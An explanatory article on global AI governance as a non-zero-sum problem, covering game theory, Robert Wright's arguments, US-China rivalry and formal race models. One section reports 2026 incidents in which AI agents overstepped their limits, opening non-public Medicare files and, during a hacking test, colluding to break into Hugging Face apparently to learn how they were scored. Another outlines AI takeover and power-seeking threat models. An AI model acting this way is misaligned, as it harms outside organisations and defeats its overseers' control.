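# Global governance of AI as a non-zero-sum coordination problem between nations

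## What does it mean to call AI a non-zero-sum problem between nations?

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the rules and institutions through which states coordinate how people build and use AI, without a government above them. States compete over AI because it could bring military and economic advantage, but they also share an interest in some of its results. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen, the epidemic would spread through rival countries alike. Game theorists, who study choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, call this mix of opposed and common interests non-zero-sum. Much of the debate over AI and international politics is about whether self-interested states would hold back from a dangerous race, and whether institutions strong enough to restrain them would concentrate too much power.

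### Shared gains and shared losses

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern distinguished zero-sum from non-zero-sum games in the 1940s. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. In a non-zero-sum game, the sides can also gain together or lose together. The journalist Robert Wright gives examples of both in the introduction to his book *Nonzero* (2000), excerpted in the blog post *zero sum and non zero sum* (2011). His zero-sum examples are tennis, chess and boxing. His non-zero-sum example is the crew of Apollo 13, three astronauts aboard a damaged spacecraft in 1970, whose interests overlapped entirely.

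Popular accounts tend to leave out the possibility that both sides lose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI that goes far beyond*, explains the term as one side's win not necessarily being the other's loss, which is correct but covers only shared gains. Scialabba (2026), reviewing Wright's latest book for UnHerd, treats "non-zero-sum" as another word for "cooperative". But the term describes a situation, however people behave in it. Two countries that fight a nuclear war are also in a non-zero-sum situation, because both can lose.

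Most real cases mix shared and opposing interests. In *Technology and Interdependence*, a lecture at Stanford, Wright (2003) gave the example of doubles tennis, where partners win or lose together but the two pairs want opposite things. His international example was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All of the countries would have suffered from the extra ultraviolet radiation, but their chemical firms went on competing for customers.

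A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Neither guarantees a good result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side's dominant strategy is to defect, or refuse to cooperate. Both sides therefore defect, which is a Nash equilibrium, but both would be better off if they had both cooperated.

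Cooperation is easier to sustain in the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each prefers to cooperate if they expect the other to and to defect otherwise. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on whether the hunters trust each other. Which of these games an AI race resembles varies between formal models.

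In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, as when a company releases a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals abroad. A global public good, such as the ozone layer, is one that every country can benefit from whether or not it helped pay, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. Each state therefore has an incentive to let others pay. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, observes that powerful states have repeatedly preferred to let others solve common problems that they themselves acknowledge.

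### Promises without an enforcer

Two firms that distrust each other can sign a contract because a court will enforce it. States have courts too, but no police force can compel a great power to obey them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler rather than chaos. A state that promises to slow its AI programme will keep the promise as long as that suits it, or as long as other states can punish a breach severely enough to deter it.

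Theorists have disagreed for centuries about how much states can cooperate under anarchy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. Realists hold that each state will use whatever means it has to survive, even at the expense of others' basic interests. Theorists of "international society" reply that states have long followed norms and rules without anyone ruling them. Thomas Hobbes, whom realists often claim as an ancestor, wrote in 1651 that leagues between states were lawful and "profitable for the time they last".

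World government, which the Encyclopedia defines as all humankind united under one political authority, would remove the anarchy. The legal scholar Richard Falk, whom the Encyclopedia cites, says it would require at least compulsory third-party settlement of disputes, disarmament of states, a global legislature able to enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership. Global governance is a less demanding arrangement, which Anne-Marie Slaughter, another legal scholar the Encyclopedia discusses, describes as collective organisation and regulation "without coercion".

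In practice the line is less sharp than these definitions suggest. The World Trade Organization has no force of its own, but it can put pressure on a country that breaks the rules by authorising another member to retaliate with tariffs. The political scientist Thomas Weiss thinks that voluntary networks are plainly inadequate for global problems and that effective governance will need some supranational features. Showing that nations share a problem therefore does not establish how much compulsion is needed to solve it.

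### Wright's argument, from *Nonzero* to *The God Test*

Wright has argued since *Nonzero* that shared problems push people towards governance on a larger scale. *The God Test* (June 2026) applies this argument to AI. It starts from technology, which binds together the fates of larger and larger groups of people. In one of Wright's small examples, the Shoshone of North America hunted rabbits with nets so large that they needed several people with different tasks, which drew families into cooperation (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons, 2001, *A Cosmic History of Globalization*). Farming, writing and long-distance trade did the same for more people over longer distances.

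Interdependence creates opportunities for cheating and theft as well as cooperation, so a larger group needs rules that cover all its members. In Wright's account, chiefdoms, states and leagues of trading cities all provided such rules. According to the review of *Nonzero* in *The Long View*, he argues that systems of governance tend to expand until they cover the economic systems they serve. Since trade, disease and pollution now cross every border, Wright expected the next expansion to be global. By 2001 he was saying that states would have to give up some of their sovereignty and hold one another to their commitments, and he saw the World Trade Organization and the European Union as early signs that they could.

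Wright argues that AI ties together the fates of all nations. In June 2023, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023) urged the United States to draw China into an international effort to guide the technology. Wright compared this change in scale to the American decision in the 1940s to contain the Soviet Union. He gave his reasons more fully in an interview with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). He argued that an AI-assisted bioweapon, or a hacking program that copies itself between data centres, could come from any country and reach every other, so national policy alone cannot keep a nation safe. Its government needs to know that nobody elsewhere is building certain kinds of AI, and it can know this only if other governments let it check.

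Wright contrasts this with the view, common in Washington and in parts of the AI industry, that the United States must reach the most powerful AI before China does. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of this view. Wright told Lichtenberg that he thinks Amodei is sincere but that the idea is "suicidal". Rozenshtein made a fair objection. Even a committed hawk would agree that cooperation with China would be good if it were available, just as the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would have been glad to see both sides disarm, but the hawk doubts that it is available. If AI is non-zero-sum, both countries could gain from an agreement, but they may still be unable to reach one.

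Wright wants the rules needed for AI to centralise as little power as possible. He told Rozenshtein that he prefers "global governance" to "world government" partly because the phrase provokes less hostility and partly because "government" suggests more centralisation, which he considers always dangerous and especially so with AI. He worries that if global institutions turned totalitarian, no outside competitor would be left to rival them. He wants the world's nations to keep a say, and he does not want to move any closer to global governance than the technology demands. He adds that the United States and China could do much of the work between themselves. Wright does not say which powers an international body would hold or who could overrule it, and the fear of a world state that he shares with his critics depends largely on such details.

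### What reviewers doubt

Several reviewers reject the historical trend. The New Republic's reviewer, who is sympathetic to international institutions, calls the idea that evolution has a direction nonsense, because bacteria and algae are still here, many simple creatures evolved recently, and many complex ones died out. *The God Test*, a review on the blog Finite Ape, agrees that selection favours complexity in some environments and simplicity in others. Wright holds that ordinary natural causes can give evolution a direction, but Finite Ape's reviewer denies that it has even this kind of direction.

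Recent politics also gives the sceptics some support. The economist Danny Quah (2024) argues that economic ties once held the world together because breaking them was expensive, but that integration now helps to drive states apart. If he is right, interdependence can produce rivalry where Wright expects rules. Quah still sees room for cooperation. He proposes separating the areas where only zero-sum outcomes are possible from those where nations can all gain, and building arrangements that work even when each nation pursues only its own interest.

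The case for governing AI does not depend on evolution having a direction. In *The God Test*, a podcast conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith that shares the book's title, Wright concedes that he could have made his core point without the history of life. That point needs only two premises, that some AI dangers cross borders and that no state can shut them out alone.

It is harder to get from needing governance to having it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama identified this problem in "Evolution's Hidden Purpose", his review of *Nonzero* in *The Wilson Quarterly*. He was sympathetic to the idea that history has a direction over thousands of years, but he pointed out that most games have several equilibria, and that the one players reach is often arbitrary and worse than another they could have reached. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the equilibrium is to cheat. Societies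 can stay in a bad equilibrium for a very long time. Economists have argued that China spent most of a millennium in a low-growth trap. Fukuyama thought planetary governance might come, but only after nuclear war or ecological collapse, and perhaps as a giant police state. His objection matters more for AI than for most subjects, because those who fear the technology think they have only years to act, and a tendency that appears over millennia is little help to them.

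Goldsmith makes the same point with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. In his judgement it has failed because the materials have peaceful uses, much of the work happens in private and university laboratories, inspectors would struggle to verify anything, and countries with an advantage are slow to give it up. He counts this among the easiest of the problems that Wright wants governments to solve. Wright replied that the convention has no enforcement mechanism even on paper, and that the chemical weapons treaty, which provides for sanctions, is more promising. Bad design therefore explains some of the failure, but Wright's reply does not explain why governments chose that design, and Goldsmith's doubt is about what governments will choose.

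In both *Nonzero* and his 2001 talk, Wright argues that much of the cooperation within societies came from rivalry between them, since a common enemy pulls people together. That is a problem for future global cooperation, because humanity as a whole has no rival society to unite against. In *The God Test*, Wright proposes that AI itself can fill this role as a "big common threat". The New Republic reviewer answers that 80 years of nuclear threat have made people neither wiser nor more cooperative. That goes too far, since governments did agree to limit nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, though nine states still have them. Scialabba makes a more careful pessimistic case, that the argument for governing AI is obvious, but so were the arguments for nuclear disarmament and for cutting greenhouse gases.

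Wright has two answers. First, he suggested to Goldsmith that natural selection made people most alert to threats that seem alive, and AI seems more alive than a warming climate does. This is a conjecture about psychology, but it has some plausibility, and the *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor also raises the possibility that an outside threat might end old quarrels. Second, governments had already acted in the months before the conversation, when the United States opened talks on AI with China and arranged to examine powerful models before their release. He attributes both steps to alarm over the hacking ability of one model, Anthropic's Mythos, which had caused no disaster. Wright does not predict success, which he thinks will also require a change of outlook, in particular more of what he calls cognitive empathy, the ability to understand how a situation looks to an adversary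 without necessarily sympathising. He fears that it may also take a catastrophe.

Finite Ape's reviewer raises an objection that neither answer resolves. A country gets little from nuclear weapons in peacetime beyond deterrence, so rivals who agree to do without them may be just as well off. AI brings immediate benefits, and the firms and states that develop it keep much of the return. Restraint on AI therefore means giving up more, and private companies would lose out as well as governments.

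### Who the players are

The United States and China matter most, because nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, comes from companies in those two countries. Other governments hold parts of the supply chain for the specialised chips that run these systems. The Netherlands has the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced chips, South Korea supplies much of the memory used with them, and Japan provides essential materials and equipment. The remaining states, well over a hundred, cannot build frontier AI or block it, but they would share in its benefits and its accidents. Wright notes that some want models trained on their own data so that American systems do not dominate them. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba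 in China, also act in their own interests, racing one another as well as serving national ambitions. Wright recounts that when DeepSeek surprised the industry with a strong model, OpenAI said it would bring forward a release, and a safety researcher he interviewed showed that the company had not followed its usual testing procedures.

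## What do nations stand to gain or lose together, and what do they compete for?

Two rival countries can have common interests in some results of AI and compete over others. An AI system that nobody could stop would endanger both countries, while a new medicine could benefit both if neither kept it from the other. But only one of them can have the stronger army. People who disagree about how states should behave often accept that all of these stakes exist but differ over their size.

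### Losses that would cross borders

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), describes how this could happen. Developers train a very capable system that ends up with goals different from theirs. Whatever those goals are, more resources and power would help the system reach them, so it may seek both at people's expense. The danger is the same wherever the developers work, because a program that can rent or break into servers can run in any country with data centres.

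People could also lose control gradually. Companies and armies may hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so move faster, until people have little say left. This pressure crosses borders, since a country that keeps people in charge is at a disadvantage if its rival does not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a similar incentive among firms. AI makes work cheap to produce, but people still need time to check it. A firm can therefore profit by deploying systems that nobody has checked, while the rest of society bears part of the risk. The firm has the same incentive when the people who bear the risk live abroad and cannot vote for a government that would regulate it.

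Two incidents in 2026 were small examples of AI systems affecting organizations other than their developer. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident became public in September. In July OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

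The Australian case is better evidence of spillover between countries, because an American company's system reached files that a foreign public body had kept private. Both companies in the Hugging Face breach were American, though developers in many countries rely on Hugging Face. Neither case was a full loss of control, since OpenAI could still act against its agents and moved to contain them after tracing the July attack. Two incidents at one company are also weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. But the July breach shows that a developer can intend to keep its agents isolated and fail, and that outsiders then suffer some of the harm.

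An AI system that obeys its user perfectly can still do harm if the user misuses it. Travellers could carry an AI-designed pathogen abroad before they felt ill, and border checks would come too late. Cyberattacks spread because organisations everywhere run the same software, so a flaw found in one country exposes computers in many. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* cites experts who fear that models in Anthropic's Mythos class could greatly speed up attacks on banks, whose systems are interconnected and often decades old.

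AI companies build safeguards against such uses into their models, and some users look for "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore those safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible for any developer at present. A state's exposure therefore depends partly on the least careful developer of a sufficiently capable model, wherever that developer is. A country with good hospitals and well-defended networks would suffer less damage than others, which gives governments a reason to invest in their own defences as well as to cooperate.

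Rival armies also share an interest in not going to war by mistake, since both sides would suffer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Better intelligence analysis could locate missiles and submarines, making a surprise attack look feasible. A government that believed its enemy could do this, even wrongly, would be more likely to launch early on ambiguous warnings. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do serious damage, or disable command posts, without crossing an obvious nuclear threshold. If AI speeds up military decisions, leaders will have less time to notice an error or use a hotline. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI might also reduce these risks if it proved more reliable than the people it advises. It is uncertain which effect is larger.

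Both governments at least say they recognise this danger. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported a more general call from Xi to keep AI under human control. Such statements are easy to make, and neither country can learn from them how the other's weapons work.

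### Shared gains, and the power to exclude

Trade in AI can benefit both sides. A hospital that rents a foreign model to read scans gets a service it could not have built, and the seller gets paid. The benefits of scientific results spread further, because once someone publishes a proof or the structure of a useful molecule, researchers everywhere can work with it. Supporters of fast development expect AI to raise economic growth and help cure diseases. Research on keeping AI under control could also be a shared gain, because a method one country discovers may make a rival's systems safer.

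Xi presents China as a supporter of sharing AI. In July 2026 he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Open-source software is free for others to copy and change. The offer can serve both shared and competitive interests, because poorer countries would gain an alternative to expensive Western systems and China would gain influence over the technology they use.

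Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue more generally that the United States and China have misunderstood their situation. In their account, a race is a contest for something that is rival (one side's use prevents the other's) but not easily excludable (neither side can easily keep the other from using it). AI models are the opposite, because one country can use a model without taking it away from another, but the owner can refuse access, as OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, did when he shut out users in China. Babic and Wong conclude that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt.

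The conclusion does not follow from a good being non-rival and excludable. Economists usually call such a good a club good, and subscription television is a standard example. Whether a club's members face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each would gain by cheating, which those two properties do not determine. The premise is also too broad. A model is non-rival as a file that anyone can copy, but running it takes chips and electricity, and a processor busy with one user's work is unavailable for another's. A lead is rival by definition, since two countries cannot both be ahead.

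Babic and Wong are more persuasive about particular gains. They point to cheaper electronics for American households and to the mistakes that rivals could avoid by talking to each other, such as overestimating a threat and escalating in response. They also mention the leverage the United States gets when the world depends on its technology. But leverage is something one country has over another, so it belongs with the goods that states compete for.

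American export controls show how far a government can exclude a rival. For years they restricted the chips that run AI and the tools for making them. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry whom Babic and Wong quote, thinks the controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. Policy has since both loosened and tightened. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor, in return for a 25% fee. By November 2026 he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and a rule further restricting its access to advanced ones took effect on the day he met Xi, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

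The barrier is incomplete. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) note in *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* that Nvidia processors have reached China despite a law against selling them there. Exclusion also gives the excluded country a reason to develop its own supply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump himself as saying that if America does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". And a government cannot recall a model that its developer has released for anyone to download, as DeepSeek has done with its own. Excludability thus depends partly on what governments and developers choose to do and which tradeoffs they accept. Governments can slow a rival down by excluding it, but they may also make it self-sufficient sooner.

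In June 2026 the United States went further and restricted access to AI models themselves. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

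This supports the claim that AI is excludable, because a government cut off access to a model worldwide with one order to one company. But exclusion can be crude, since the company had to disable the model for everyone to keep foreigners out. The episode is weaker evidence about the government's motives. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of jailbreaking Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, and disputed that the method was dangerous. If that was the concern, the United States was trying to prevent misuse, a loss nations share, by barring all foreigners from the model.

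### What only one side can have

Military power is the clearest example of something nations compete for, because its value to one nation depends on how much its rivals have. If two armies both acquire drones that find targets twice as fast, neither may be any safer than before. A state that falls behind has to worry about coercion even if it never fights.

States also compete for economic rents, which are profits above what a seller needs to stay in business. A country that leads in AI models might still see much of this profit go elsewhere. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to push the price of any measurable work down towards the cost of the computing power it uses. The rents would then move to whatever stays scarce, such as reliable data for checking results, proof of where information came from, and firms willing to insure against an AI system's mistakes. This is a theoretical prediction,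 and for now chipmakers and AI companies earn a great deal.

The largest prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate all other states. Those who think AI could provide one usually begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. A country with AGI could automate most of its labour, including scientific research. Its economy and technology would pull ahead, and it could use both to build weapons. If AI systems improved their own successors, this might happen very fast, and a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that in such a race "the free world's very survival will be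 at stake".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough for one country to dominate others. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. If so, domination would require a very large lead, which may be hard to build. More computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up to it. Followers can also use the leader's model to train their own, a technique called distillation. And military strength still depends on large numbers of physical weapons. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom they cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and found reason to doubt that AI advances would quickly bring military dominance.

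Rivals can also take away a nation's lead through theft or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that observers at the time generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model could catch up overnight in one respect, but it would still need enough chips to run the model widely and enough skill to improve it. If theft failed, a desperate government could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

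These arguments make a decisive advantage less likely without ruling it out. Better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns that apply to chips and data, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether they would. Sabotage could also prevent domination, but it would be an attack by one nuclear power on another. Governments might launch such an attack merely because they believed that a decisive advantage was near, even if they were wrong, so competing for that advantage could itself cause a shared loss.

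### How much a state minds its rival's gains

Even when an agreement would benefit both sides, a government may refuse it because the rival would benefit more. Scholars of international relations argued about this in the 1980s and 1990s in what became known as the relative-gains debate. A simple formula expresses the idea:

U = own outcome − r × rival's outcome

Here U is how satisfied the state is with a result, and r is how much it minds its rival doing well, from r = 0, where it cares only about its own outcome, to r = 1, where it cares only about the gap between its own outcome and its rival's.

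Suppose a disaster causes each side a loss of L. The state's own loss lowers U by L, while its rival's equal loss raises U by rL, so U falls by L(1 − r) overall. This is half of the state's own loss at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 1, where the state would be indifferent to a disaster that ruined both sides.

The effect is stronger when a policy also lets a state gain at its rival's expense. Suppose racing would transfer an amount T from the rival to the state but cause each of them an expected loss of E. The state would value the transfer at T(1 + r) and weigh the loss as E(1 − r). With r = 0, it would race only if E were smaller than T. At r = 0.5 it would tolerate an E of up to three times T, and at r = 0.9 up to nineteen times T, so small differences in r matter a great deal when r is close to 1.

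In "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states under anarchy care about relative gains, meaning whether a partner gains more from an agreement than they do, because they fear that the partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Dividing by 1 + k, which leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, gives the formula above with r = k/(1 + k). Because r stays below 1 however large k becomes, such a state may sacrifice a good deal to avoid falling behind but still prefers survival to shared ruin.

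Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and its partner's, to be higher between long-standing adversaries, in matters of security, and where a gain in one area easily becomes power in another. All three conditions hold for AI between the United States and China.

Two replies published in 1991 limit the argument. Robert Powell built a model in which states care only about their own outcomes, yet still worry about a partner's gains if the partner could later use them to attack. How much they worry depends on how much a state would lose by fighting. When those losses would be very large, an advantage is hard to exploit, and cooperation becomes possible. Nuclear weapons make the losses from war between great powers extremely large, which in Powell's terms should lower r. A decisive strategic advantage would have the opposite effect, because its holder could use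 force with few losses. The size of r therefore depends partly on whether governments believe such an advantage is attainable.

Duncan Snidal showed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states. With more states, two that cooperate both gain on everyone else, and one that refuses to deal with a rival falls behind the others. These incentives to cooperate are weaker for frontier AI than for most subjects because the United States and China dominate it. But some accidents would hurt those two countries more than the rest of the world, so even a government that cared only about its rank would have a reason to avoid them.

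Nobody can observe r directly, but governments' behaviour offers some clues. The US government wants China to buy more American farm goods, which benefits both countries. A government with r = 1 would see no point in any exchange that benefited the two sides equally. Chip sales are harder to interpret, because even a government that cared only about staying ahead would have a reason to sell if it shared Trump's worry that China will otherwise make its own chips. This suggests that r is low for soybeans and considerably higher for advanced chips.

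For a catastrophe, r is probably well below 1. If r were close to 1, a government would hardly mind losing its own cities as long as its rival lost as many, and it would have no reason to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Yet Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in November to continue such discussions. A state can still behave as if r were high if its leaders think a shared disaster is very unlikely, because they will then give it little weight however much they would mind it. Much of the disagreement over AI may therefore be about how likely disaster is, and less about how much states resent one another's success.

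### The case for winning

Trump expressed the competitive view at the United Nations in September 2026, in a speech quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He said, "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins". "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general. He rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could deal with problems. In November he repeated that America was first and China second, and added that "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

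The strongest form of the argument is that losing this contest could be permanent. If AI does give a decisive advantage, an authoritarian winner could impose its terms on everyone else, and no later election or alliance would undo them. The danger that people lose control of AI, on the other hand, is uncertain, and the leading country may be the best placed to reduce it, because its researchers can study the most capable systems and use them to help with the research. A global agreement would also restrain the leader more than the follower, and the follower could catch up by cheating.

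Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that winning would not remove most of the shared dangers. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. These are a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions until society breaks down, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. A technical solution for giving AI the right goals would address only the takeover. The other dangers require political agreements and institutions, which take time to build. A winner that cut these preparations short to get ahead would be less protected.

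They also argue that racing harms safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more dangerous ones replace them. The leader could use part of its lead to slow down, but only if the lead is large, and their arguments about theft and imitation give reason to doubt that it would be.

Trump's position is less purely competitive than his slogan. At the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management. The next day he said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set "some joint guardrails", as KJZZ reported. He gave no details, but if he believed AI was zero-sum, he would have nothing to agree with Xi about. He objects to multilateral rules but is more open to bilateral ones.

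These replies only partly answer the case for trying to win the race. If China would race no matter what the United States did, American restraint would give up the lead and leave most of the shared danger in place.

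## Is it in a nation's own interest to hold back?

A state deciding whether to race has to weigh how bad a catastrophe would be, how much its own haste adds to the danger, and what its rival is likely to do. In some formal models of this choice, a self-interested state holds back, while in others it races even when this leads to its own ruin. The results differ largely because of different assumptions about how much one state's restraint reduces the danger.

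### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Two states, A and B, each choose to race or to pause. Without a catastrophe, a sole lead is worth 1, parity is worth 0.5 to each state, and being left behind is worth 0. If a catastrophe happens, each state gets −C instead, whatever its position was. A C of 4 means a catastrophe is four times as bad as a sole lead is good. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both states pause, 10% if one races and 15% if both race.

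If A races while B pauses, A has a 90% chance of a sole lead, worth 1, and a 10% chance of losing C, so it expects 0.9 − 0.1C. B has the same 10% chance of losing C and gains nothing otherwise, so it expects −0.1C. If both race, each has an 85% chance of parity, worth 0.5, and a 15% chance of losing C, so each expects 0.425 − 0.15C.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 | A: −0.1C, B: 0.9 − 0.1C |
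| A races | A: 0.9 − 0.1C, B: −0.1C | A: 0.425 − 0.15C, B: 0.425 − 0.15C |

If A expects B to pause, A does better by racing when 0.9 − 0.1C is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below 4. If A expects B to race, A does better by racing too when 0.425 − 0.15C is more than −0.1C, which is true when C is below 8.5.

Below C = 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Between 4 and 8.5, each state wants to do what the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. Above 8.5, pausing is the dominant strategy, so a state should pause even if it knows that its rival will race.

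The game also shows how much trust the stag hunt requires. At C = 6 a state that pauses gets 0.5 if its rival pauses and −0.6 if its rival races. A state that races gets 0.3 or −0.475. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is better when

0.5q − 0.6(1 − q) > 0.3q − 0.475(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 38%. At C = 5 the state would need to be 64% confident in its rival, and at C = 8 only 6%. A government that fears catastrophe more can afford to trust less.

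These thresholds depend heavily on how much risk the second racer adds, which here is 5 percentage points on top of the first racer's 10. If a joint race carried a 20% risk, both thresholds would be 4 and there would be no stag hunt, because any state willing to pause when its rival pauses would also pause when its rival races. If the second racer added no risk, racing would be the better reply to a racing rival however large C was, since it would yield 0.45 − 0.1C while pausing would yield −0.1C.

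### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use payoffs of the same form to ask when a state would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. They model two states that can differ in strength, and call the stronger the Frontrunner and the weaker the Laggard.

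The model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the Frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and a state that loses without a catastrophe gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. C is again the harm from a catastrophe, relative to a safe win worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the outcome less predictable, so the stronger state does not always win.

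A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with zero for a state that pauses and still wins. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In these surveys, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but many respondents put the chance of some extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The 15% is therefore an assumption informed by opinion, since nobody has measured the risk.

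Depending on these variables, the two states are in one of four worlds. In Preemption, a joint race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the Laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

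Two formulas mark the boundaries. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × (1 − P) − 1

and will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For evenly matched states, with P = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

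| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The world of Trust lies between the two thresholds. Reducing the winner's advantage lowers both, so anything that leaves the loser of the race better off also makes restraint easier. This is a practical option because governments can promise to share benefits, even though they cannot choose how dangerous the technology is.

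Getting both nations to pause is harder when one is ahead. If the Frontrunner leads by 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, it has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will pause whatever the Laggard does once C is above about 1.4, but the Laggard will race against a pausing Frontrunner until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the Laggard takes advantage of the Frontrunner's pause by racing.

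In other models, too, the outcome depends heavily on the state that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The danger comes from a capable laggard in a very hostile relationship with the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps its promise because the other would otherwise stop keeping its own. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither very large nor very small.

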